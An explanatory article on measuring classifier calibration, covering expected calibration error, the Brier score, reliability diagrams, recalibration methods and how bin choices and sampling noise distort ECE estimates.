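# Expected calibration error and the Brier score: what they measure and why they can rank classifiers differently

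## What does it mean for a classifier's probabilities to be reliable?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into "spam" and "not spam". Most modern classifiers output a number between 0 and 1 for each category, which people read as a probability. This reading is justified if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that among cases given probability p of belonging to a category, a fraction p do belong to it. The two most common measures in published reports on calibration are expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the distance between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities. They can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders because ECE measures only calibration, while the Brier score also depends on how well the probabilities separate cases that belong to a category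 from cases that don't.

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace the idea to weather forecasting and quote an explanation from the UK Met Office. Over many days with a forecast of an 80% chance of rain, it should rain on about 80% of them, so a single dry day does not make the forecast wrong. They also reprint a table from 1920 that checks 123 rain forecasts in this way. Fifteen of the forecasts gave a 40% to 49% chance of rain, and it rained after eight of them (53%), so those forecasts were somewhat low.

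To state this formally, write X for the input, Y for the outcome (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and f(X) for the probability of a positive that the classifier outputs. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs,

P(Y=1 | f(X)=p) = p.

The left side is the frequency of positives among all cases with score p. Subtracting p from it gives the calibration gap at p. A positive gap means the stated probability was too low.

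Calibration is a condition on groups of cases with the same score, so the true probabilities can vary widely within a group. Cases with a score of 0.7, for example, might be a mixture of near-certainties and coin flips that averages 70%. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that when an easy case and a hard case receive identical probabilities, calibration does not help a user decide which to trust. A much stricter property would require the right probability for every combination of input features. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call this strong calibration and consider it practically unachievable. Calibration within each demographic group falls between the two in strictness.

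The weaker property still matters because decisions depend on it. If a false positive is four times as harmful as a false negative, acting only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8 minimizes expected harm. This threshold is correct only if cases with a score of 0.8 are positive 80% of the time.

Suppose that a classifier scores 100 face images for "smiling", with these results:

| Score for "smiling" | Images | Actually smiling | Observed frequency |
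|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 |

Half of the hundred people are smiling, so the base rate is 0.50. The scores carry real information, since smiles are four times as common at 0.90 as at 0.10. But only the score of 0.50 matches its observed frequency. (With forty images, eight smiles where calibration predicts four could be partly luck. Take the frequencies here as exact.)

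### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of cases labelled correctly once a threshold has turned probabilities into labels, so it depends only on which side of the threshold each probability falls. Changing every 0.90 in the example to 0.60, and every 0.10 to 0.40, would alter no label at a threshold of one half, but it would greatly change the calibration. Accuracy and calibration also don't always improve together. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. ConvNeXt, a recent network, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

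Discrimination here means how well the scores separate positive from negative cases, not unfair treatment of demographic groups. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for scores that carry no information and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which Van Calster and colleagues illustrate with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then get advice against the more extensive surgery.

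A classifier can therefore have either property without the other. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, give the two standard cases. A forecaster that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated. On the hundred faces, it would give 0.50 to every image and half of the images would show a smile, but its forecasts would not help anyone tell the faces apart. A classifier that gives 0.51 to every smiling face and 0.49 to every other face ranks the faces perfectly and labels them all correctly at a threshold of one half, but its calibration gaps are +0.49 and −0.49. Petersen and colleagues call such a classifier maximally miscalibrated. That is too strong, since giving 0.01 to the smiling faces and 0.99 to the rest would double the gaps, but the two properties are independent either way.

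A classifier can rank patients perfectly and still give them misleading probabilities. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease and tested them on 61 patients. All five reached an AUROC of 1.00, but one of them, a logistic regression, put 14 of the 23 healthy patients above the decision threshold. Its accuracy was 77% and its ECE was 0.345. Adjusting its probabilities with separate data reduced the ECE to 0.022. The test set is tiny and evidently easy, so the exact values deserve little weight.

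### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency on the vertical axis against stated probability on the horizontal axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. In the smiling example, the point for score 0.10 is at height 0.20, above the diagonal; the point for 0.50 is on the diagonal; and the point for 0.90 is at height 0.80, below the diagonal. The vertical distance from the diagonal to a point is the calibration gap. The points do not show how many cases each represents, so many authors add a histogram of the scores, which here has bars of 40, 20 and 40.

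A real classifier usually gives almost every case its own score, so the analyst has to group neighbouring scores into bins and plot one point per bin. The diagram can depend heavily on how the scores are grouped. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) drew very different diagrams from the same rain forecasts using nine, ten and eleven bins. They also recommend uncertainty bands, because with few cases even a calibrated classifier's points will fall off the diagonal by chance.

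The line through the example's three points is flatter than the diagonal, which means the classifier is overconfident. Its probabilities are too near 0 for the unlikely cases and too near 1 for the likely ones. An underconfident classifier produces a line steeper than the diagonal, because its scores are too close to the middle. Silva Filho and colleagues suggest reading the diagram horizontally, since a developer can change the scores but not the frequencies. In the example, the left point is too far left and the right point is too far right, so the correction is to move both towards the centre.

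A classifier can also be wrong in the same direction at every probability. Its points all lie below the diagonal if it overstates the chance of a positive, and above it if it understates that chance. The ovarian tumour model understated the risk across nearly its whole range, and doctors found 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

In much of the deep learning literature, the same name refers to a different diagram, so it helps to check the axes of a published diagram before reading it. The horizontal axis of this version shows confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts, and the vertical axis shows accuracy. On these axes, overconfidence puts points below the diagonal everywhere. In the example, a score of 0.10 for "smiling" means predicting "not smiling" with confidence 0.90, so the forty images with that score are grouped with the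 forty that scored 0.90. Of these 80 predictions, 64 are right, and the two points that lay on opposite sides of the diagonal become a single point at (0.90, 0.80).

Classifiers can be overconfident or underconfident, and the direction of the error seems to depend on the task as much as on the model, so it needs checking each time. In 2017, classifiers seemed to err towards overconfidence. That year, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a small, old-fashioned image network had confidence close to its accuracy, while a much deeper and more accurate one had confidence well above its accuracy. Hekler and colleagues later found that newer image models were underconfident on images like those they had trained on. Results are mixed for models that handle language. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overconfidence on logical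 reasoning questions and underconfidence on easier question sets. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found overconfidence in all the vision-language models it tested on questions about medical images, and larger models did no better.

### More than two classes

With several classes the output is a list of probabilities that sum to 1. Say that a classifier of hair colour gives an image 0.6 for black, 0.3 for brown and 0.1 for blond. Researchers use three definitions of calibration for such outputs:

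- Confidence calibration looks only at the predicted class. Among all images whose highest probability is 0.6, whatever the colour, the prediction should be right 60% of the time.
- Classwise calibration looks at each class separately. Among all images with 0.3 for brown, 30% should have brown hair, and likewise for every other class and value.
- Multiclass calibration looks at the whole list. Among all images with exactly (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the true colours should divide 60/30/10.

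Multiclass calibration implies both classwise and confidence calibration. Confidence calibration is much weaker. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. After an adjustment, a statistical test at the 1% level did not reject confidence calibration, but the same kind of test firmly rejected classwise calibration. The probabilities for one class were off in the same direction in every bin, and those for another class were off in the opposite direction. Pooling the predicted classes had largely hidden both errors.

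More surprisingly, classwise calibration does not guarantee confidence calibration either. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a counterexample with 40 cases in four groups of ten:

| Stated probabilities | True classes among the ten cases |
|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |

For every class, each stated probability matches how often the class occurs. For instance, the first class has probability 0.4 in twenty cases and occurs in 3 + 5 = 8 of them, or 40%. But in each of the top two rows the highest probability is 0.4, and the predicted class is correct in only 4 + 3 = 7 of the twenty cases in those rows, or 35%.

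With only two classes, classwise and multiclass calibration coincide, but confidence calibration is still weaker, although Silva Filho and colleagues say that all three coincide. If the smiling example is changed so that all forty images with a score of 0.90 show a smile, the classifier has a confidence of 0.90 on eighty images and is right on 32 + 40 = 72 of them, which is exactly 90%. Its confidence calibration is perfect, yet it understates the chance of a smile by 0.10 whether the score is 0.10 or 0.90.

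### Recalibration

Miscalibration is often easy to correct. Recalibration leaves the trained classifier unchanged and uses held-out cases with known outcomes to learn a function that improves its probabilities. Two common methods work on the logit, z = ln(p/(1−p)), which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number T and converts the result back into a probability. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.50, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. In the smiling example, T = ln 9 / ln 4 ≈ 1.58 turns 0.10 into 0.20 and 0.90 into 0.80 and leaves 0.50 unchanged, which removes all three gaps. Platt scaling replaces z with az + b. The extra term b lets it raise or lower all the probabilities together, which temperature scaling cannot do with two classes because it never changes 0.50. Isotonic regression assumes no particular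 curve and fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the held-out outcomes. It is flexible, but it can be erratic when there are few held-out cases.

Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores when a is positive, so it cannot improve discrimination. Isotonic regression can reduce discrimination because it gives every case on the same step of its fitted function the same probability.

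*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison to date, tested dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth curves generally did better than step functions. Platt scaling on the logits was among the best methods for two-class problems. For older kinds of model on tabular data, however, no method consistently beat leaving the probabilities unchanged. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found a different pattern in data on customers leaving a telephone company. Isotonic regression did best on four of five models, and temperature scaling failed on tree-based models trained with extra weight on the rarer class. Because these results come from a single dataset, they are better evidence of an exception than of a general rule.

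All these methods assume that future cases will resemble the held-out ones. When Hekler and colleagues severely corrupted their test images, one network's ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without recalibration. Eniolade took the versions of the kidney classifiers that had done best on the original data and tested them on 97 patients from another hospital. Of these patients, 24% had the disease, compared with 62.5% in the original data, and seven of the 24 input features were missing. The classifiers' ECE, which had been at most 0.022 on the original test patients, rose to between 0.68 and 0.76.

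## What does expected calibration error measure, and how is it computed?

Expected calibration error is the average distance between a classifier's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. On a reliability diagram, it is the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, where each point counts in proportion to the number of cases it represents. With f(X) again standing for the stated probability of a positive and Y for the outcome,

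ECE = E | P(Y=1 | f(X)) − f(X) |.

The expression between the bars is the calibration gap at the score f(X), and E means the average over all the cases that the classifier might be given. For a classifier with only a few distinct scores, this average is the size of the gap at each score times the share of cases with that score, summed over the scores. A calibrated classifier has an ECE of 0.

Suppose someone treats a classifier's scores as true probabilities and chooses the action that looks best, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Gopalan and Hu (2025) show in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that the average loss, compared with the best possible use of the same scores, is at most twice the ECE. An ECE of 0.08 therefore limits the average loss to 0.16 per decision. For some classifiers, the loss is only about the square of the ECE (0.0064 in this example), even in the least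 favourable decision problem.

### The binned estimate

If each test case has its own score, the "observed frequency" at that score is 0 or 1, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier will appear to have large gaps. Grouping the cases into bins, as for a reliability diagram, gives the binned ECE:

1. Take n test cases that played no part in training or recalibration. For each one, record the stated probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1.
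2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, and put each case into the bin that contains its stated probability.
3. In each bin b, calculate the mean stated probability and the observed frequency of positives.
4. Subtract the first from the second to get the calibration gap, and drop the sign.
5. Multiply by n_b/n, the share of cases in the bin, and add up the results.

As a formula,

binned ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · | observed frequency in b − mean stated probability in b |.

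Step 3 uses the mean of the probabilities in the bin, which can be far from the bin's midpoint. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) shows a bin from 0 to 0.1 in which the mean stated probability is 0.02 and the observed frequency is 0.08. The gap is 0.06, but measuring from the midpoint of 0.05 would give 0.03.

For the hundred face images, three equal bins give:

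| Bin | Images | Mean stated probability | Observed frequency | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.08. If all hundred images are put into a single bin instead, the mean stated probability is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.50. Half of the people are smiling, so the gap and the ECE are both 0.

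A bin's gap times its number of cases equals the number of positives, here smiles, minus the sum of the stated probabilities. The lowest bin has eight smiles where the scores imply four, and the highest has 32 where they imply 36. With three bins, we take the absolute value of each difference before adding, which gives (4 + 0 + 4)/100 = 0.08. With one bin, the +4 and −4 cancel before we take the absolute value, so the result is 0. The same cancellation can happen inside any bin that mixes scores that are too high with scores that are too low, which is one reason the choice of bins matters.

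The result changes again if the calculation compares confidence with accuracy. Eighty of the images then have a confidence of 0.90, and the other twenty have 0.50. The mean confidence is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, and the classifier is right on 64 + 10 = 74 of the hundred images. Even with a single bin, the ECE is therefore 0.82 − 0.74 = 0.08. The errors don't cancel, because in this comparison both are overconfidence and have the same sign.

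With one bin, the same classifier thus has an ECE of either 0 or 0.08 on the same images, depending on which probability goes into the formula.

### One name for several quantities

Foster and Vohra proposed the quantity underlying expected calibration error in 1997, according to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025). Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht later defined "expected calibration error" with ten bins in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). Most later work cites their follow-up, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). Both papers were about two-class problems and used the probability of the positive class. In 2017, Guo and colleagues needed a measure for networks with up to a thousand classes, so they kept the name but compared confidence with accuracy in 15 bins of equal width. This became the standard version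 for neural networks.

Some researchers take the E in ECE to stand for "estimated". In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) prefer "estimated calibration error" because the binned formula is an estimate of an expectation, not the expectation itself. Kängsepp and colleagues also prefer this name.

One formula can serve several purposes because it needs only a yes-or-no event and a stated probability for that event. The three common choices are:

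| Version | Stated probability | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-class ECE | Probability of the positive class | The case is positive |
| Confidence ECE | Highest probability in the output | The predicted class is correct |
| Classwise ECE | Probability of each class in turn, with the results averaged over classes | The case belongs to that class |

*Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2021) also defines a multiclass version that conditions on the whole list of probabilities, but notes that researchers almost never use it because it is so hard to compute.

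One version of ECE can be zero when another is not. In the variation on the smiling example where all forty images with a score of 0.90 show a smile, the positive-class ECE is 0.08 with three bins, but the confidence ECE is 0. For two classes and exact scores, confidence ECE can never be larger than positive-class ECE, because it merges the cases at p with those at 1−p, and merging can cancel gaps but not enlarge them. With more classes, confidence ECE can be larger than classwise ECE. In the forty-case counterexample from Silva Filho and colleagues, the classwise ECE is 0 and the confidence ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.

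The choice can also determine whether a recalibration method appears to work. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) recalibrated an ImageNet classifier by histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin on held-out data. Confidence ECE fell by more than three quarters, from 0.067 to 0.015. A version of ECE that differed only in handling each class separately fell by less than a fifth, from 0.224 to 0.181. Some of that remaining error is probably noise, since splitting the images by class leaves few in each bin. But Nixon and colleagues give a good practical reason to look beyond the predicted class, which is that a physician may care a great deal about the probability of the second or third most likely disease. Confidence ECE does not test those probabilities.

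The standard ECE averages the absolute sizes of the gaps. Averaging their squares instead gives more weight to large gaps, which Roelofs and colleagues prefer because very poorly calibrated predictions tend to do more harm. In the smiling example, the average squared gap is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.008. Some authors report this number, which is the calibration loss that forms part of the Brier score, and others report its square root, 0.089. The ECE always lies between the two, because squaring shrinks any gap smaller than 1 and the root of an average square is never below the plain average.

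Maximum calibration error (MCE), which Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues introduced together with ECE, is the largest gap in any bin, 0.10 in the example. It is meant for high-risk uses where the worst case matters, but a few predictions can determine it. Guo and colleagues recalibrated a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, using Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues' method of averaging over many ways of binning the held-out data. Confidence ECE fell from 4.6% to 0.54%, the best result of the six methods they tried on that network, but MCE rose from 34% to 73%. The bin with the 73% gap must have held fewer than 1% of the test images, since a larger bin would have pushed ECE above 0.54%.

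Sources sometimes use the same names and symbols for different quantities. The University of Washington course note *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics* multiplies each gap by its share of cases before taking the maximum, so its "MCE" for the smiling example is 0.04. It also uses "SCE" for squared calibration error, while Nixon and colleagues use it for static calibration error, their classwise measure. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* writes the formula with "acc" and "conf", as Guo and colleagues do, but its "accuracy" is the fraction of positives.

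In machine learning papers, "ECE" without a qualifier usually means confidence ECE with absolute gaps and equal-width bins. Roelofs and colleagues described 15 such bins as the most popular choice, and *JUCAL* (2026), which recalibrates text and image classifiers, still uses them. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also compares confidence with correctness in equal-width bins. Medical papers on a single diagnosis may instead use the probability of the positive class. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, for example, compares the stated probability of cancer with its observed rate in 15 bins that hold equal numbers of images. Two published ECE values are comparable only if they use the same event, treatment of the gaps and binning.

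### What ECE leaves out

ECE loses the direction of the error. Keep the observed frequencies in the smiling example at 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, and consider three sets of scores:

- 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, which are overconfident;
- 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, which are underconfident;
- 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, which are too high at both ends.

With three bins, all three sets have an ECE of 0.08. But the first set needs a temperature above 1 and the second needs one below 1. Temperature scaling cannot correct the third, because no temperature lowers both 0.30 and 0.90. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) also points out that a single nonzero ECE can include overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others. A reliability diagram or a list of the signed gaps shows the direction of the error in each bin.

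ECE also doesn't measure discrimination. A forecaster who gives 0.50 to all hundred images has an ECE of 0, compared with 0.08 for the classifier whose scores help to find the smiles. Even a constant score of 0.55 would have a lower ECE than that classifier, at 0.05. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* warns of the same weakness on easy tasks. If a model is right 97% of the time, attaching a confidence of 0.95 to every answer gives an ECE of only 0.02, but the user learns nothing about which answers to check.

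A small change in the forecasts can sharply raise ECE even when it improves discrimination. Changing the constant forecast of 0.50 to 0.51 for every smiling face and 0.49 for every other face makes the ranking perfect, but it raises the population ECE from 0 to 0.49. Gopalan and Hu use a similar example to argue that a classifier with a large ECE may still be close to calibrated, since a tiny change to its scores might remove the whole error.

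These examples all arise because ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected value. With unlimited data, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets an ECE of 0 by reporting them, but would also get 0 by always reporting the base rate, so ECE is not strictly proper.

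On a finite test set, a forecaster who states the true probabilities can even get a higher ECE than one who ignores the differences between cases. Hartline and colleagues consider cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states these probabilities exactly gives each case a different score. Without bins, each gap is the distance from that score to an outcome of 0 or 1, so the measured ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gives every case the same score, so the outcomes are averaged together and the measured ECE shrinks towards 0 as the test set grows.

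Binning reduces this penalty but doesn't remove it. In a similar example from *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 10,000 cases and 15 equal bins, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities can expect an ECE of about 0.012 from chance variation within the bins alone, while one who always says 0.5 can expect about 0.003.

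Hartline and colleagues also prove, more generally, that for any test set and any scores, replacing every score with the average of all the scores never raises the positive-class ECE. This follows from the counting argument in the smiling example. A constant score puts all cases in one bin, where surpluses and shortfalls of positives can cancel, whereas with several bins ECE adds up the size of each bin's surplus or shortfall.

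A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can exploit ECE more directly. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes a forecaster who predicts 1/2 for a series of uncertain cases, more than half of which turn out positive. The forecaster then predicts 1/2 for cases that are certain to be negative, until exactly half of all the cases given that forecast are positive. The final ECE is 0, even though some of the forecasts were deliberately false.

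A small change to the formula removes the reward for misstating probabilities when all the forecasts come before any outcome. For each bin, Lu and colleagues square the difference between the sum of the stated probabilities and the number of positives, then add up the squares and divide by n². The expected value is the sum of two parts, one that is zero when the forecaster states the true probabilities and one that comes from chance variation in the outcomes, which the forecasts can't change. No forecast can therefore have a lower expected score than the true probabilities. But a constant forecast equal to the average true probability of the test cases has the same expected score, so even the corrected measure does not reward a classifier for telling those cases apart.

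## How much does the choice of bins change the result?

Binned ECE depends on where the analyst puts the bin edges, and moving them can change it by more than real differences between classifiers do. Nixon and colleagues construct an extreme case with 1,000 predictions. The classifier has a confidence of 0.52 on 450 of them, all wrong, and 0.58 on the other 550, all correct. With ten equal-width bins, every prediction falls in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the mean confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With fifteen equal-width bins, an edge at 0.533 separates the wrong predictions from the correct ones, and the ECE becomes 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.42 = 0.465.

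Binning can make ECE too low or too high. Wide bins lower it by averaging out calibration gaps of opposite sign. Bins with few cases raise it because they show gaps that are due only to chance.

### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length. Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of test cases, so they are narrow where scores are common and wide where scores are rare.

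The difference matters because scores usually cluster near one end of the range. An accurate image classifier has a confidence near 1 on most images, and a model that predicts a rare disease gives most patients a probability near 0. Nixon and colleagues point out that one or two equal-width bins then typically account for most of the ECE.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 predictions have a confidence above 0.933, where the top one of fifteen equal-width bins begins. Half of the 900 have a confidence of about 0.95 and are right 98% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of about 0.99 and are right 96% of the time. The top bin then has a mean confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.97, so these 900 predictions add nothing to the ECE. Fifteen equal-mass bins would hold about 67 predictions each, and almost none of them would mix the two halves, so the same 900 predictions would add close to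 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027.

Equal-mass bins, by contrast, can group the less confident predictions too coarsely. The remaining 100 predictions, whose confidences might range from 0.3 to 0.93, fill only one and a half bins, so gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel there when they have opposite signs. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is serious if a user most needs to judge the uncertain cases correctly.

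Under either scheme, the ECE can change sharply depending on how tied scores are assigned to bins. In the smiling example, suppose that 14 of the twenty people with a score of 0.50 are smiling, instead of ten. The number of smiles minus the sum of the stated probabilities is then +4 at 0.10, +4 at 0.50 and −4 at 0.90. With two equal-width bins, the score of 0.50 lies on the edge between them. Software that puts it in the lower bin gives an ECE of (8 + 4)/100 = 0.12, while software that puts it in the upper bin gives (4 + 0)/100 = 0.04.

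With two equal-mass bins, the ECE can depend on how tied scores are split, even with the original ten smiles at 0.50. Each bin must hold fifty images, so ten of the twenty images with that score go into the lower bin, and a program that only sorts the scores may pick them by their order in the file. The ECE is 0.08 if five of these ten show a smile, 0 if only one does, and 0.18 if all ten do. A random order would nearly always give a value between 0.04 and 0.12. Keeping tied images together removes this problem, but the bins then no longer hold exactly equal numbers of images. Dimitriadis and colleagues name ties at bin edges as the typical reason why reliability diagrams with equal-mass bins remain unstable, sometimes even in large datasets.

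### Averaging inside a bin hides gaps

With unlimited data, binned ECE is never higher than the true ECE, but it can be lower because gaps of opposite sign cancel inside a bin. For the same reason, splitting a bin can raise the ECE but not lower it. Binned ECE equals the true ECE only if all the gaps within each bin have the same sign.

How much miscalibration the bins hide depends on how quickly the gap between the score and the observed frequency changes sign as the score rises. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) considers a classifier whose scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. The observed frequency is alternately 0.2 above and 0.2 below the score, in 25 full cycles, so the true ECE is 0.2. If this range is divided into ten equal bins, each contains five half-cycles. Four of them cancel, so the binned ECE is 0.2/5 = 0.04. Few real classifiers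 are likely to have such a jagged pattern, but an analyst cannot tell from the binned ECE whether one is present.

### Sampling noise creates gaps

Chance variation in the outcomes gives even a perfectly calibrated classifier a positive binned ECE, because ECE uses absolute values, so chance differences in separate bins don't cancel. The expected size of this effect, the noise floor, is easy to estimate. Suppose n test cases are divided into B equal-mass bins, and the stated probabilities in a bin are all close to p.

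1. The bin holds n/B cases, so its observed frequency varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)) · √(B/n).
2. With enough cases in the bin, this variation is roughly normal. The mean absolute value of a normal variable centred on 0 is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation.
3. Each bin has a weight of 1/B. If p is similar in all the bins, the weighted average over bins is therefore the same as the value for one bin.

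This gives

expected binned ECE ≈ √(2/π) · √(p(1−p)) · √(B/n).

If p differs between bins, √(p(1−p)) becomes its average over the bins. For p near 0.9, the noise floor is:

| Bins | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.054 | 0.017 | 0.005 |

An ECE of 0.03 from 1,000 cases and fifteen bins is therefore not evidence of miscalibration if most scores are near 0.9. Halving the floor requires four times as many cases or a quarter as many bins. The floor also differs between test sets of different sizes, and between demographic groups of different sizes within one test set.

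Noise adds more to the ECE of well-calibrated classifiers than to that of poorly calibrated ones. When the true gap in a bin is large compared with the chance variation, the variation raises the absolute gap about as often as it lowers it, and the effects nearly cancel. When the true gap is small, the variation usually raises it. As a result, good classifiers have more similar ECEs than they should. With 1,000 cases, fifteen bins and p near 0.9, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected ECE of 0.029, while one with a true gap of 0.01 in every bin has an expected ECE of 0.030. The difference in expected ECE is only about a tenth of the true difference.

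To find the floor for any classifier and any set of bins, an analyst can keep the scores, simulate outcomes with the stated probabilities, recompute the ECE, and repeat many times. An observed ECE well above the simulated values is evidence of miscalibration.

Finer bins average away less of the miscalibration but give noisier estimates, so the best number of bins depends on the amount of data. Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that the number of bins with the least bias grows with the size of the test set. Chatterjee and Barber cite a theoretical result by Futami and Fujisawa that the number of bins should grow with the cube root of the number of cases, so ten times as many cases would need about twice as many bins. The usual practice is to use ten or fifteen bins regardless of the amount of data.

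### What tests of binning found between 2019 and 2022

In 2019, Nixon and colleagues showed that the choice of bins could reverse conclusions about which recalibration method works better. They applied eight methods to one network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked the results under each of 32 versions of calibration error. Under standard confidence ECE with equal-width bins, temperature scaling came first and isotonic regression fifth. With equal-mass bins and everything else unchanged, temperature scaling came fifth and isotonic regression second.

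Nixon and colleagues also checked how much the rankings changed as the number of bins varied from 10 to 50. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.59 for measures with equal-mass bins and 0.37 for measures with equal-width bins. They recommended equal-mass bins for this reason. But in another of their experiments, where different measures ranked ten trained models, the measures with equal-width bins agreed with one another slightly more, at 0.58 against 0.51 on CIFAR-10. The true calibration error of the networks was unknown, so neither experiment could show which ranking was right.

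Roelofs and colleagues solved this problem in work first posted in 2020 and published in 2022, with a test that they call bias by construction:

1. They took the outputs of ten trained image networks. For each, they fitted a smooth distribution to the confidences and a smooth curve to the accuracy at each confidence.
2. They treated the fitted distribution and curve as the truth, which let them calculate the exact calibration error.
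3. They drew 1,000 artificial test sets from this known truth and calculated the binned ECE of each.
4. The average of these values minus the exact error is the bias.

Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins on all three image collections they used, though the advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where the confidences are less crowded. The noise calculation suggests that this is partly because they averaged squared gaps, so chance adds about p(1−p)/n for every occupied bin, however few cases it holds. Equal-width bins include nearly empty ones in the middle of the range, where p(1−p) is largest, while most equal-mass bins lie close to 1, where it is small. The advantage of equal-mass bins is therefore less certain for ECE with absolute gaps, in which a nearly empty bin counts for less.

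In their simulations, reliably detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably. These limits applied even to the better of the two estimates they compared.

The bias also affected the choice of recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared the calibration error of three methods on each of the ten networks. Standard binned ECE gave the same best method as their best estimate of the true error for only three networks, while their own improved estimator did so for seven. This test compared recalibration methods within each network, so it does not show how often binning puts different networks in the wrong order.

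Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) argued in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* that a free choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", deliberately or not, and that this is especially worrying when a regulator wants one standard for everyone. They computed the ECE of a small image network on the ImageNet training images with different numbers of bins. The ECE hardly changed on all 1.28 million images, but it varied greatly on single classes of about 1,300 images, such as wild boar or sunglasses.

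Part of that variation probably comes from their formula, which weights each bin by its width. With equal-width bins, a bin with three images then counts as much as one with nine hundred, whereas the usual ECE would give it almost no weight. But their mathematical argument also holds for the usual ECE. If an analyst adds bins in proportion to the data, keeping 16 cases in each, B/n stays at 1/16 and the noise floor never falls. In their simulations with 16 cases per bin, perfectly calibrated and miscalibrated data had similar ECEs regardless of sample size.

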